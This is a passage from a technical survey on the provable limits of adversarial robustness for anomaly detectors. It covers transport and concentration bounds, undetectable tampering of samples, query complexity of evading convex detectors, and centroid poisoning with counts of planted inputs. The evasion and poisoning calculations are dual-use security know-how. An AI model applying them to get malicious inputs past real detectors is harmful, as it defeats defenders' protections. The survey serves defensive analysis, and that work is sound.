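Suppose the normal inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 10, the malicious ones are 3, 11, 20 and 30, and ε is 1. Two of the four malicious inputs can be paired with a normal input within reach, 3 with 2 and 11 with 10, so the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to at least 50%. A detector with no false alarms misses 3 and 11. Flagging 2 as well would let it catch 3, which lowers the miss rate by 25 percentage points but raises the false alarm rate by the same amount.

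Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, proves an identity that makes this limit exact. For any set U of inputs, a detector that flags everything within ε of U catches all the malicious inputs in U, whatever the adversary does, and its false alarm rate is the share of normal data within ε of U. The identity implies that choosing U well can bring the detection rate minus the false alarm rate arbitrarily close to the share of pairs more than ε apart in the best pairing.

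A curve computed for one adversary also applies to the other after rescaling. If Bhagoji's formula gives a minimum error of 10% when both classes can move by 2, then the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 20% when malicious inputs can move by 4 and benign inputs can't move.

The limit on the sum of the two error rates is loose when few false alarms are acceptable. In the bell-curve example with shifts of 4, the sum must be at least 32%, so at 1% false alarms the limit on the detection rate is 69%, while the true maximum is 37%. The detector with the smallest sum has a false alarm rate of 16%, which is too high for most security teams. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) extends the transport result to classes of unequal frequency, which is equivalent to weighting the two kinds of error differently. If a false alarm is weighted about 14 times as heavily as a miss, the limit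 at 1% false alarms matches the true maximum of 37%.

Summary statistics are enough to give rough limits. Suppose the centres of the two classes are 3 apart, and 95% of each class lies within 1 of its own centre. By the triangle inequality, at most 10% of pairs can be more than 5 apart, so at a budget of 5 the error rates add up to at least 90%. Dohmatob proves a general version of this bound and a second bound that uses the Wasserstein distance. If some pairing of the two classes has an average distance of W, at most a fraction W/ε of the pairs can be more than ε apart, so at a budget of ε the error rates add up to at least 1 − W/ε. This bound is informative only when ε exceeds W.

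### What the pairing shows on images

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the theorem to two classes from each of three image collections, with 2,000 images per class. They measured the ℓ2 distance between every pair of images, marked the pairs at most 2β apart, and computed the best pairing. They compared the minimum error with the error of networks trained on attacked images.

The networks made more errors than the theorem requires, and the gap widened as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped working beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues think this happens because many of the altered images then lie close to the boundary between the classes. These budgets show where the training method fails, not where errors first become unavoidable. Reducing every classifier to chance accuracy takes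 a much larger ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets.

With ℓ∞ budgets, the classes are so far apart that the limit has little effect. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) found no forced errors between CIFAR-10 cats and dogs for budgets as high as 40/255. Many published detectors do worse than chance at 8/255, a fifth of that budget, so overlap between the sampled images can't explain their failures.

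A minimum error of zero on a sample doesn't prove that a perfect detector exists. The rule that performs best on a sample may fit chance patterns in it, so on average the two classes look at least as separable in a sample as they really are. Dohmatob notes that the number of examples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the number of features. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* also replaces each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it and computes limits for the resulting distributions, which overlap more.

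For more than two classes, *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) uses a linear program to find the minimum error from conflicts among pairs and larger groups of examples. For a detector that only separates normal from malicious inputs, conflicts between pairs are enough to find this minimum.

### Concentration in high dimensions

In some high-dimensional data, a region that contains only 1% of the inputs lies close to nearly all the others. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If a detector wrongly accepts inputs in such a region, an adversary can move almost any input into the region with a small change.

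Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, studied inputs that are strings of n random bits and an adversary who flips bits. For large n, if a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, flipping about 1.17√n bits is enough to make it wrong on half of all strings, and flipping about 2.34√n bits is enough to make it wrong on 99%. With 10,000 bits, that is about 117 and 234 flips.

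The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality for bit strings. A Hamming ball contains every string within some number of flips of a central string. By the inequality, it has the fewest strings near it of any region with the same probability. The number of bits in which a random string differs from the centre roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation √n/2. A ball that holds 1% of strings ends 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the adversary needs about 2.33 × √n/2 flips to reach it from half of all strings. Any other error region of the same size is at least as easy to reach.

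Dohmatob describes several papers that use the corresponding inequality for Gaussian data. Suppose malicious inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every feature, and a detector misses a share p of them without an attack. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, it then misses at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

The formula doesn't depend on the number of features, but typical distances between inputs grow with that number. With 10,000 features and σ = 1, two random malicious inputs are about 141 apart, yet an ℓ2 change of 2.33 raises a miss rate of 1% to at least 50%. In the example with one feature, the formula matches the threshold detector's miss rates exactly.

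These limits apply only to a detector that already makes mistakes. Diochnos and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong about the altered input, so no attack can succeed against a classifier that is always right. The transport limit has no such exception, so errors under attack can be unavoidable even when some classifier makes none otherwise. The concentration theorem also counts false alarms as errors, but an adversary gains nothing by changing a malicious input into one that causes a false alarm. To get a limit on evasion, one has to apply the theorem to malicious inputs alone, as in the Gaussian formula.

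A bigger objection is that real data may not be concentrated in this way. Diochnos and colleagues write that no limits proved at the time, including their own, covered the distribution of images. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the limits matter in practice.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses the concentration function to bound robust accuracy. For an error rate α and a perturbation budget ε, this function gives the smallest share of the data that can lie within ε of a region holding at least a share α of the data. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the highest robust accuracy possible for a classifier with an error rate of at least α.

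*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the concentration function on real data sets by searching through a chosen set of regions. Searching only some regions is enough to test the objection, because a single region with little data near it shows that errors of that size needn't make a classifier vulnerable. The paper concludes that concentration isn't the only reason existing classifiers are weak, and that the impossibility theorems shouldn't stop researchers from seeking better ones. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the limit implied by these measurements was far above the robustness of the best trained classifiers, so concentration could explain only a small part of their vulnerability. It also argues that a realistic limit must account for the labels, which the concentration function ignores.

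*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data distribution puts a large probability on sets of small volume. A malicious input stays flagged under every change within the attacker's budget only if it lies deep enough inside the flagged region, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its edge. In a ball of radius 1 with 1,000 features, only about 0.004% of the volume is at least 0.01 from the edge. Malicious inputs spread evenly through the ball would therefore nearly all be easy to disguise, and they are hard to disguise only if they are packed into a tiny part of it. Real data might be concentrated in this way, although random bit strings are not.

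### Tampering that no test can notice

The limits above apply to an adversary who disguises a malicious input. An adversary might instead tamper with normal data, such as a long series of sensor readings, and the detector must then notice the tampering. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, calculated when detection is impossible.

The untouched data are n independent readings from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adversary sees them all, then raises or lowers some of them by exactly a and leaves the rest alone. For large n, whether a test can work depends on the share of readings left alone. The critical share is

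G(a) = (4/π) · [e^(−π²/2a²) − (1/3)e^(−9π²/2a²) + (1/5)e^(−25π²/2a²) − …]

Some test reliably detects the tampering if the adversary leaves less than a threshold share of the data alone. Once the adversary can leave slightly more than that share alone, there is an attack that no test can distinguish from untouched data better than by guessing.

| Size of each change | Critical share left alone | Share that can change unnoticed |
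|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 37.1% | 62.9% |
| 3 | 73.3% | 26.7% |

The test that works below the critical share divides the number line into intervals of width a, coloured alternately black and white, with a black interval centred on 0. Untouched readings fall in black intervals more often than in white ones, and the difference between the two proportions is G(a). Changing a reading by exactly a always switches its colour, so too many changes alter these proportions. Above the critical share, the adversary can choose the changes so that the altered readings are again independent draws from the same bell curve. No test can then detect the changes, even if the defender knows the adversary's strategy.

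An adversary with an ℓ2 budget can do something similar. The n readings together form a point in n-dimensional space. The adversary moves this point a distance R, to a random point that is just as far from the origin as the original. Because the bell curve is the same in every direction, the new point has the same distribution as the old one. This works unless the original point is within R/2 of the origin. With 100 readings and R = 16, the original point is that close about 0.2% of the time, so for every test the false alarm and miss rates add up to more than 99.8%. Spread evenly over the readings, a change of this size moves each one by 1.6 standard deviations.

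An adversary can hide larger changes by seeing the data first. Suppose the adversary must change each of a million readings by 0.1, but has to choose the directions in advance. The average squared reading then rises from 1 to 1.01, which is about seven times its usual random variation, so the defender can easily detect the change. An adversary who sees the readings first can hide these changes completely. If this adversary must change every reading, Smirnov's large-sample formula puts the size of change at which detection becomes possible between 0.60 and 0.85 for a million readings.

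To stay undetectable in this way, the adversary must give up some control over the readings. The altered readings must still look like random draws from the distribution of normal readings, so the adversary can't, for example, raise their average noticeably. The result matters most where the order or exact values of individual readings have consequences. Smirnov also assumes that the defender knows the distribution exactly. A detector that learns it from examples has only an estimate, so the adversary may be able to change more without being detected.

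Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, study a related test that chooses between two known distributions but may abstain if an adversary has replaced some of the samples. They calculate how quickly each kind of error can shrink as the number of samples grows. In the simplest of their three models, once the error rates without an adversary are fixed, reducing one of the two errors under attack doesn't increase the other.

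### What a detector of altered inputs implies

Tramèr proved that rejecting altered images, as the detector from Zhang and colleagues does, is as hard as making the classifier itself robust, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the size of the alterations allowed. Many researchers had considered rejection easier.

Such a detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x with the right label and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. One can use this detector to build a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and never rejects an input. The classifier runs the detector on an input x̂ and, if the detector accepts x̂, returns the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts and returns that input's label.

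If x̂ is within ε/2 of an image x on which the detector is robust, the search always returns a correctly labelled input. It has at least one accepted input to find, since the detector accepts x. Any accepted input x′ it returns is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore, by the triangle inequality, within ε of x, so the detector must have labelled x′ correctly. The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

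The search is far too slow for a neural network in practice, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr used the construction to check 14 published detectors whose robustness had been tested only with attacks. For each one, he subtracted the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the ordinary classification error from 100% to get the robust accuracy that the implied classifier should have at half the budget. For 12 of the 14 detectors, this accuracy was higher than that of the best known robust classifier.

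| Data and norm | Detector's budget | Claimed robust accuracy | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

Only the detectors in the fourth and sixth rows passed, which means only that their claims aren't suspicious on these grounds. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks not adapted to the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

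The construction doesn't strictly refute the 12 claims, because a slow classifier might be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr argues that this is unlikely, since the evidence suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. The argument is weaker for certified accuracy, because unlimited computation could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the budget. Even so, the certified results match closely, with one classifier reaching a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and a separate detector reaching 37% at 8/255.

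Limits on classifiers also apply to these detectors, but at twice the budget. If every classifier of a certain accuracy makes at least some number of errors at a budget of ε, every detector of that accuracy makes at least as many at 2ε. Tramèr gives the detector's budget as ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε. The factor of two can also help a defender. Zhang and colleagues could halve the cutoff of their detector, which is built on a 1-Lipschitz classifier, if its guarantee had to cover only images that the detector accepts before they are altered. At a budget of 1.0, the false alarm rate would then be 58.5% instead of 95%.

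The comparison with image classifiers doesn't apply to every anomaly detector. Tramèr's search works because the input started as a normal image that the detector accepts and labels, so there is an original to find. An evasion attack starts with a malicious input that the detector flags. A detector trained on harmless programs has no classes to recover, and even ProoD's guarantee for photographs of aircraft doesn't establish whether its classifier can tell one altered animal from another.

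A weaker version does hold for any anomaly detector. Suppose malicious inputs stay flagged after any change of up to ε. The detector then gives a classifier that labels an input malicious exactly when the detector flags everything within ε/2 of it. Under this classifier, those malicious inputs remain malicious after changes of up to ε/2, and every normal input that the detector accepts remains normal after changes of the same size. The guarantee now covers both classes at half the distance, the same factor of two as in the transport limits. But this classifier only separates normal inputs from malicious ones, so a very robust detector is not implausible if the two are far apart, as in the bell-curve example with small shifts.

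## Effort counted in queries or in planted training data

A distance floor applies even to an adversary who knows where the nearest accepted input lies. An adversary who can't inspect the detector has to search for that input by submitting trial inputs and watching which ones the detector flags. One who can add to the training data can instead bring the acceptance region closer. The natural measure of effort is then the number of queries or planted inputs.

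### The near-optimal evasion problem

Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an adversary needs to evade a detector at close to the minimal cost. In the version that Nelson and colleagues study, the adversary starts with one flagged input and one accepted input. It may submit any list of feature values, and learns only whether the detector flags it. The adversary must find an accepted input whose cost is at most F times the minimum. If F = 1.1, for example, the cost may be up to 10% above the minimum.

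Two numbers determine how hard this is. One is the number of features, d. The other is the number of halvings, h, that a search along a single line would need. Suppose the minimum is known to lie between C₁ and C₂. If the adversary could test any cost in between, each test would halve the gap on a logarithmic scale, and the number of tests needed would be

h = log₂( log₂(C₂/C₁) / log₂F ), rounded up

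h is 6 when C₁ = 1, C₂ = 100 and F = 1.1. Nelson and colleagues call a family of detectors searchable if the number of queries grows at most polynomially in d and h.

Lowd and Meek solved the problem for linear classifiers by reconstructing the boundary. Nelson and colleagues extended the result to every detector whose acceptance region or flagged region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Their methods leave most of the boundary unknown. Reconstructing a general convex boundary can take exponentially many queries in d, while evading the detector may take far fewer, so showing that a detector is hard to copy doesn't show that it is hard to evade.

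### Detectors with a convex region

Many classical anomaly detectors have a convex acceptance region. It is a ball for a spherical detector, an ellipsoid for a Mahalanobis score, and a band around a flat subspace for principal component analysis. For these detectors, Nelson and colleagues prove that about d⁵ queries are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. The randomised method succeeds with high probability and works for ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and their weighted versions.

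With 30 features, d⁵ is about 24 million queries, which an operator might notice. But that figure allows for every possible convex shape. A sphere in 30 dimensions is defined by only 31 numbers, its radius and the 30 coordinates of its centre, so an adversary who knows that the detector is spherical should need far fewer queries. Nelson and colleagues prove no minimum number of queries for detectors with a convex acceptance region.

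They do prove minimums for detectors with a convex flagged region, and there the norm makes a large difference:

| Convex region | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance region | about d⁵ queries are enough | about d⁵ are enough | about d⁵ are enough |
| Flagged region | 2dh are enough; at least d and at least h are necessary | exponential in d for any fixed F | exponential in d for F below 2 |

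With 100 features and h = 6, an adversary who measures changes to the attack by ℓ1 distance needs between 100 and 1,200 queries in the worst case. When h is large, the number of queries a refined search needs grows with d√h instead of dh.

The lower bound of d queries holds for any convex cost. Suppose the adversary has made d queries or fewer, and the detector has flagged every one that costs less than C₂ and accepted the rest. These answers fit a detector that flags everything below C₂, which makes the minimum evasion cost C₂. But so few flagged points don't enclose any volume around the starting input, so the answers also fit a detector whose flagged region is thin enough in some direction that the minimum cost is C₁. No single input is close to the minimum cost for both detectors, so the adversary needs more queries.

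For ℓ2, the proved minimum is [F²/(F² − 1)]^((d−2)/2) queries. The table gives this number or d, whichever is larger, when C₂/C₁ is 100.

| Largest acceptable cost | Queries needed, 20 features | Queries needed, 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the minimum | 7 million | 2 × 10³⁷ |
| 1.5 times | 199 | 3 × 10¹² |
| 2 times | 20 | 1.3 million |
| 10 times | 20 | 100 |

A geometric argument explains the exponential growth. Suppose the flagged region looks like a ball of radius R around the starting input. Removing a cap from this ball with a flat cut at distance R/F from the centre leaves another convex region. For a detector that flags only this smaller region, the nearest unflagged input is just R/F away. The adversary can rule out this detector only by querying a point inside the cap. For F = 1.1, each query rules out only the caps whose centres lie within about 25 degrees of its direction.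 Covering every direction in 100 dimensions therefore takes an enormous number of queries.

This bound does not apply to an adversary who accepts an ℓ2 cost further above the minimum. With 100 features, the 1,200 queries that are enough for ℓ1 also give an ℓ2 cost of at most 11 times the minimum.

The exponential bound usually does not apply to anomaly detectors, because it requires the flagged region to be convex. A detector with a convex flagged region flags one compact set of inputs and accepts everything else, much like a signature for a known attack. An anomaly detector usually accepts one compact set and flags everything else, and if the accepted set is convex, polynomially many queries are enough to evade it. For nearest-neighbour detectors, kernel detectors, isolation forests and neural networks, neither region is generally convex, so these theorems give no upper or lower bound.

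### Bounds from the complexity of the boundary

Counting can give a lower bound for detectors without a convex region. Each query has two possible answers, so q queries can produce at most 2^q sequences of answers, and the adversary chooses one final input for each sequence. Suppose that, as far as the adversary knows, the detector is equally likely to be any one of 2⁴⁰ candidates, and that any single altered input within the budget evades at most 2¹⁰ of them. Together, the final inputs then evade at most 2^(q+10) candidates. To succeed half the time, the adversary needs at least 29 queries.

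Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove a lower bound on the number of queries an adversary needs to attack a classifier. The bound depends on the entropy of the decision boundary, which measures how uncertain the adversary is about where the boundary lies. They apply it to two standard learning algorithms on artificial tasks and conclude that some algorithms are inherently harder than others to attack with a limited number of queries.

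Such bounds tend to be modest because they grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the example, a trillion candidates gave a minimum of only 29 queries. The bounds also depend on the adversary not knowing which candidate is the detector. An adversary who can obtain the training data and repeat the training may be left with one candidate and need no queries.

### When a query bound protects a real system

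Nelson and colleagues assume that the adversary can submit any point in feature space and always gets a correct answer. They acknowledge that a real adversary must submit working objects, such as emails, and may see only some of the answers. Evasion may therefore take more queries than the d⁵ result suggests, but the proved lower bounds still hold.

However, those minimums are worst cases over a family of detectors. At least one detector in the family takes that many queries to evade, but the one in use may take fewer. The minimums also don't apply to an adversary who sees the detector's score, because a score carries more information than a yes-or-no answer.

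Many adversaries may not need to query the detector. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, point out that someone who can listen to the protected application's traffic sees roughly the same normal data as the detector and can train a close copy of it. They therefore assume that the adversary knows the detector exactly.

A query limit is most useful when the operator can act on it. Each flagged query raises an alarm, and the searches of Nelson and colleagues start from the input that the adversary wants to get accepted, so the adversary's intention is easy to infer. Nelson and colleagues ignore secrecy in order to analyse the best possible attack. An adversary who has to stay unnoticed may be able to make far fewer queries than the proved minimum.

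### The number of planted inputs that moves a centroid

For the poisoning attack described at the start, Kloft and Laskov calculate how many inputs an adversary must plant to move a self-updating spherical detector towards an intrusion. The sphere's radius r is fixed, its centre starts as the mean of n normal inputs, and the adversary plants each input where it is most effective, at the edge of the current sphere.

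If the detector keeps all its data, the i-th planted input is one of n + i, so it moves the mean by r/(n + i). After i planted inputs, the centre has moved, in radii, by

1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Moving it by k radii therefore takes at least n(e^k − 1) planted inputs. With n = 1,000 and k = 3, the bound is 19,086, and the exact sum gives about ten more. Nelson and Joseph had found this kind of exponential growth in 2006.

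A detector that keeps every input adapts slowly to real changes in traffic, so many detectors keep only n inputs. Suppose each new input replaces a point at the current mean. Each planted input then moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it, so moving the centre by k radii takes kn planted inputs.

| Distance moved, in radii | Planted inputs, all data kept | Planted inputs, average one replaced |
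|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,414 | 5,000 |

The choice matters little for an intrusion just outside the sphere and a great deal for a distant one. A larger n raises both counts proportionally but slows adaptation.

If the detector removes a random old input, the average displacement is the same as in the last column. Kloft and Laskov say that removing the oldest input can be handled in a similar way, but their recursion gives a faster attack when the oldest input is removed. At first the detector discards only original inputs, which lie on average at the old centre, so each replacement moves the mean by more than r/n. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by 3 radii takes about 1,700 planted inputs instead of 3,000. Once all the stored inputs are planted, the centre moves at about 2r/n per input, twice the speed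 in the formula.

Removing the stored input most similar to the new one preserves variety in the data, but in Kloft and Laskov's simulations, planted inputs still moved the centre at a roughly constant speed. The simulations used 100 normal inputs drawn from a bell curve in 2 to 100 dimensions, and 500 planted ones. The speed was higher in more dimensions, and in high dimensions the centre moved faster than under average replacement. These attacks maximised the gain at each step, so an attack planned several steps ahead might move the centre even faster.

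### Limits on what planting can achieve

So far the adversary has supplied every new input. In practice, normal traffic keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. Let ν be the share of new inputs that the adversary plants, and suppose the detector replaces an average old input each time. If the centre is currently k radii from where it started, a planted input moves it forward by 1/n of a radius, and a normal one moves it back by k/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)k, so the average displacement never exceeds

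ν/(1 − ν) radii

With 5% of the traffic, the adversary can move the centre by only 0.053 radii on average, even with unlimited time. Moving it by 3 radii would require 75% of the traffic. This is a much stronger guarantee than a bound requiring exponentially many planted inputs, because an adversary whose share of the traffic is fixed cannot get past the limit by planting more.

An intrusion more than ν/(1 − ν) radii outside the original sphere should therefore stay flagged on average. Kloft and Laskov print the reverse condition for a failed attack, a distance from the centre smaller than ν/(1 − ν), but this would describe inputs that are easy to get accepted.

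The cap limits only the average displacement, so chance can move the centre further. For n = 1,000 and a 5% share, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a long-run standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii, almost half the cap. The variation shrinks as n grows. The average displacement approaches the cap quickly, reaching 61% of it after 1,000 new inputs, only about 50 of them planted.

The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every normal input throughout. A sphere that has moved far enough starts to reject some of them, which weakens the pull of normal traffic and speeds up the attack. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the false alarm rate exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to a saved safe state. The cap on the average displacement then becomes

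(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)) radii

| Share of traffic planted | Cap if all normal inputs are accepted | Cap with false alarms limited to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.122 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.263 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.020 |

The safeguard weakens the guarantee only slightly and removes the least realistic assumption. It does add the assumption that normal data are symmetric about the original centre along the direction of the attack. It also requires the operator to know the false alarm rate during the attack, which means finding out which flagged inputs were normal. For a large share of traffic, the formula probably overstates the danger, since a sphere that has moved by a full radius will often reject far more than 1% of normal inputs and trigger the reset.

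Both caps depend on ν, which the defender has to estimate. An attacker may be unable to send 5% of all requests to a busy public server without attracting attention, but may easily do so on a server that gets few requests.

### Tests on web traffic

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests over ten days at a German research institute and drew a sample of 2,950. For the malicious data, they launched 69 attacks in a virtual network, based on 20 real exploits, and adjusted them to match the recorded requests in details such as web addresses.

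The detector represents each request by the three-byte sequences it contains, which gives about 16.8 million possible features. To test ordinary detection, Kloft and Laskov computed the centre from 1,000 normal requests and measured how well the detector separated these attacks from normal requests, counting only false alarm rates below 1%. Before any poisoning, the detector scored 0.987, where 1 is perfect.

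A detector that replaces the most similar stored input is weaker when inputs have many features. But Kloft and Laskov prove that the best attack lies within the space spanned by the stored inputs and the direction of the intrusion, so with 1,000 stored inputs, the adversary gains nothing from having more than about 1,001 features.

They report that the experiments confirmed that the bounds are tight and the safeguards practical. An earlier check used artificial data, with n = 100,000, 5% of inputs planted and 500,000 updates. The average displacement over ten runs closely followed the predicted curve.

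A real adversary can't always build a request whose features lie exactly at the best position. Kloft and Laskov find that requests close enough to that position exist, but using them increases the effort by a moderate constant factor. Ignoring this difficulty overestimates the adversary, so a lower bound on effort still holds.

### How planting lowers the floor for a later evasion

An adversary can plant training inputs that move a spherical detector part of the way towards the intrusion, then alter the intrusion slightly to cover the remaining distance. Combining the two may be easier than doing either alone. If the sphere's centre moves by a distance m, the triangle inequality shows that the distance from any input to the sphere falls by at most m. It falls by exactly m when the centre moves straight towards that input.

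In the numerical example, the radius is 5 and the input (6, 8) lies 5 outside the sphere. With n = 1,000, the remaining floor in ℓ2 is:

| Planted inputs | All data kept | Average input replaced | Oldest input replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 250 | 3.88 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| 500 | 2.97 | 2.50 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 1.53 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,719 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the adversary controls at most 5% of the traffic and the detector replaces an average input, the floor stays at about 4.74 on average, however long the adversary keeps planting data. A defender can thus extend a distance certificate to a self-updating detector by subtracting the greatest displacement from the original floor. Because Kloft and Laskov's caps apply to averages, this gives an expected floor, which needs an allowance for chance variation.

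Their results also hold for kernel versions of the centroid detector, but the displacement is then a distance between transformed inputs. Converting it to a change in the original features requires a further bound on how fast the transformation varies.

Nearest-neighbour detectors can be far more fragile than centroid detectors. In the earlier example, the threshold is 0.9 and the flagged input is 2.4 from the nearest stored example, so the floor is 1.5. If the detector stores whatever it accepts, one planted input 0.9 closer to the flagged input cuts the floor to 0.6, and a second brings the flagged input inside the acceptance region. The size of the training set makes no difference, because a single stored example is enough to extend the region. A centroid moves slowly because it averages over many inputs.

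### Detectors that poison themselves

A self-updating detector can also fail without an attack. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a July 2026 preprint, analyses detectors that store inputs they have flagged as anomalous and score new inputs by their similarity to the stored ones. If such a detector stores a few normal inputs by mistake, it starts to flag other normal inputs as anomalous and stores more of them.

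Let ρ be the share of the memory that consists of such mistakes. The theory assumes that the share of mistakes among the next admissions is, on average, a + bρ, up to a maximum of 1. The number a is the rate of mistakes with a clean memory, and b measures how strongly old mistakes cause new ones. If b is less than 1, ρ settles where the two shares are equal:

ρ = a/(1 − b)

With a = 0.02 and b = 0.5, mistakes eventually make up 4% of the memory. Raising b to 0.95 increases their share to 40%. If a is at least 1 − b, or if b is 1 or more, mistakes eventually fill the whole memory. The number b plays the same role as the reproduction number of an epidemic.

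The preprint measured these quantities in 96 combinations of data and feature extractor, covering images, text and documents. The straight-line formula fitted well, and b was always between 0.929 and 0.959. In every case a was large enough for complete poisoning. The preprint attributes the narrow range of b to the detectors' admission rule rather than to the data. This rule adds a fixed fraction of each batch to the memory.

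That rule also explains why detectors do worst when anomalies are rare and arrive in bursts. Most batches then contain only normal inputs, but the detector must still admit some of them as "anomalous". When anomalies made up 1% of the stream and arrived in bursts, all 96 detectors became worse than their frozen versions, by up to 0.41 in AUROC. Across the streams with bursts and at most 10% anomalies, the average loss was 0.163, and a repeat with new random seeds gave 0.114. Detectors that instead kept a memory of normal inputs lost much less, 0.026 on average.

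The proposed remedy is to decide what enters the memory by comparing inputs with a fixed reserve of normal data, never with the memory itself, so one mistaken admission can't lead to others. With the preprint's settings, an average of at most about 0.6 normal inputs per batch of 64 enter the memory, even if an adversary who knows the reserve chooses all the anomalous inputs. In the experiments, normal inputs admitted by mistake never made up more than 11.1% of the memory, compared with over 90% without the remedy.

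The bound on mistakes per batch can still let mistakes make up a large share of the memory. If the detector admits six inputs per batch, a bound of 0.6 mistakes limits them to a tenth of those inputs. If an adversary disguises most anomalies so that the detector admits only one input per batch, the same bound allows a share of 60%.

The preprint's proof doesn't limit how far planted inputs can shift a model of normal data. It relies on the wrongly admitted inputs being normal ones, whose scores the adversary doesn't control, whereas in the centroid attack the adversary plants those inputs and chooses them freely. The preprint's guarantee and Kloft and Laskov's therefore cover opposite errors, although the preprint presents the remedy as completing their programme.

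A fixed admission rule would still help a centroid detector if it updated its centre only with inputs inside the original sphere. The mean of points in a sphere can't lie outside it, so the centre can never move by more than one radius, however many inputs the adversary plants. Any intrusion more than two radii from the original centre therefore stays flagged, but the detector also can't follow legitimate traffic beyond that limit.

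## What a proved bound means for a system in use

Whether a certified lower bound protects a system depends on the adversary and on how the operator runs the detector. Five conditions have to hold:

1. The distance measure reflects what a change costs the adversary.
2. The floor is higher than the adversary can afford.
3. The floor holds at the threshold the operator uses.
4. Most malicious inputs have such a floor.
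5. The detector in use is the one the proof describes, with the same settings and software.

### How each condition can fail

A change that is easy to make can be huge in the usual norms. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that certificates in these norms are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts of an image. In an extreme case, shifting a 28×28 image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere. This is an ℓ2 change of 28, about 100 times the largest budget in OCSDF's tests.

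A proof for a small budget can be valid and still offer little protection against an adversary who can make larger changes. One of Zaro's detectors, a convolutional network trained on labelled network attacks, still flagged 90.9% of attack connections under the strongest attack tried when the adversary could roughly double a typical feature. It flagged only 18.7% when the adversary could multiply a typical feature by about five.

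A detector can perform well on average across thresholds and still fail at the threshold in use. Zaro's boosted tree ensemble, trained without any port scans, had an AUROC of 0.949 on them but flagged only 10% of them at a 1% false alarm rate. Similarly, some image detectors have a guaranteed AUROC but no useful guarantee at a fixed threshold.

A lower bound above zero may also exist for only a few malicious inputs. Zaro trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal inputs and whose error serves as the anomaly score. Its AUROC was 0.90, but at a 1% false alarm rate it flagged an average of 4.6% of malicious connections. The rest evaded detection without any changes, so no proof technique could give them a lower bound above zero.

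The last condition can fail even if the detector's weights don't change. When Zaro set thresholds on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the false alarm rate rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. An operator who raises the threshold to get back to 1% has to recompute every certificate. Software errors can also invalidate a certificate, for example when a program rounds numbers that the proof treats as exact. Cullen and colleagues recommend shared, audited code for certification, modelled on a similar project for privacy software, where researchers have already developed attacks that exploit rounding.

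### The dispute over certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that certificates may provide more "security theater" than protection. Their main argument is that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different label but doesn't show that the current label is right. If an adversary has already disguised a spam email well enough, the classifier can certify it as harmless. Their extreme example is a smoothed classifier that gives every input the same label with a score of 0.75, and so certifies every input even though it cannot tell any of them apart.

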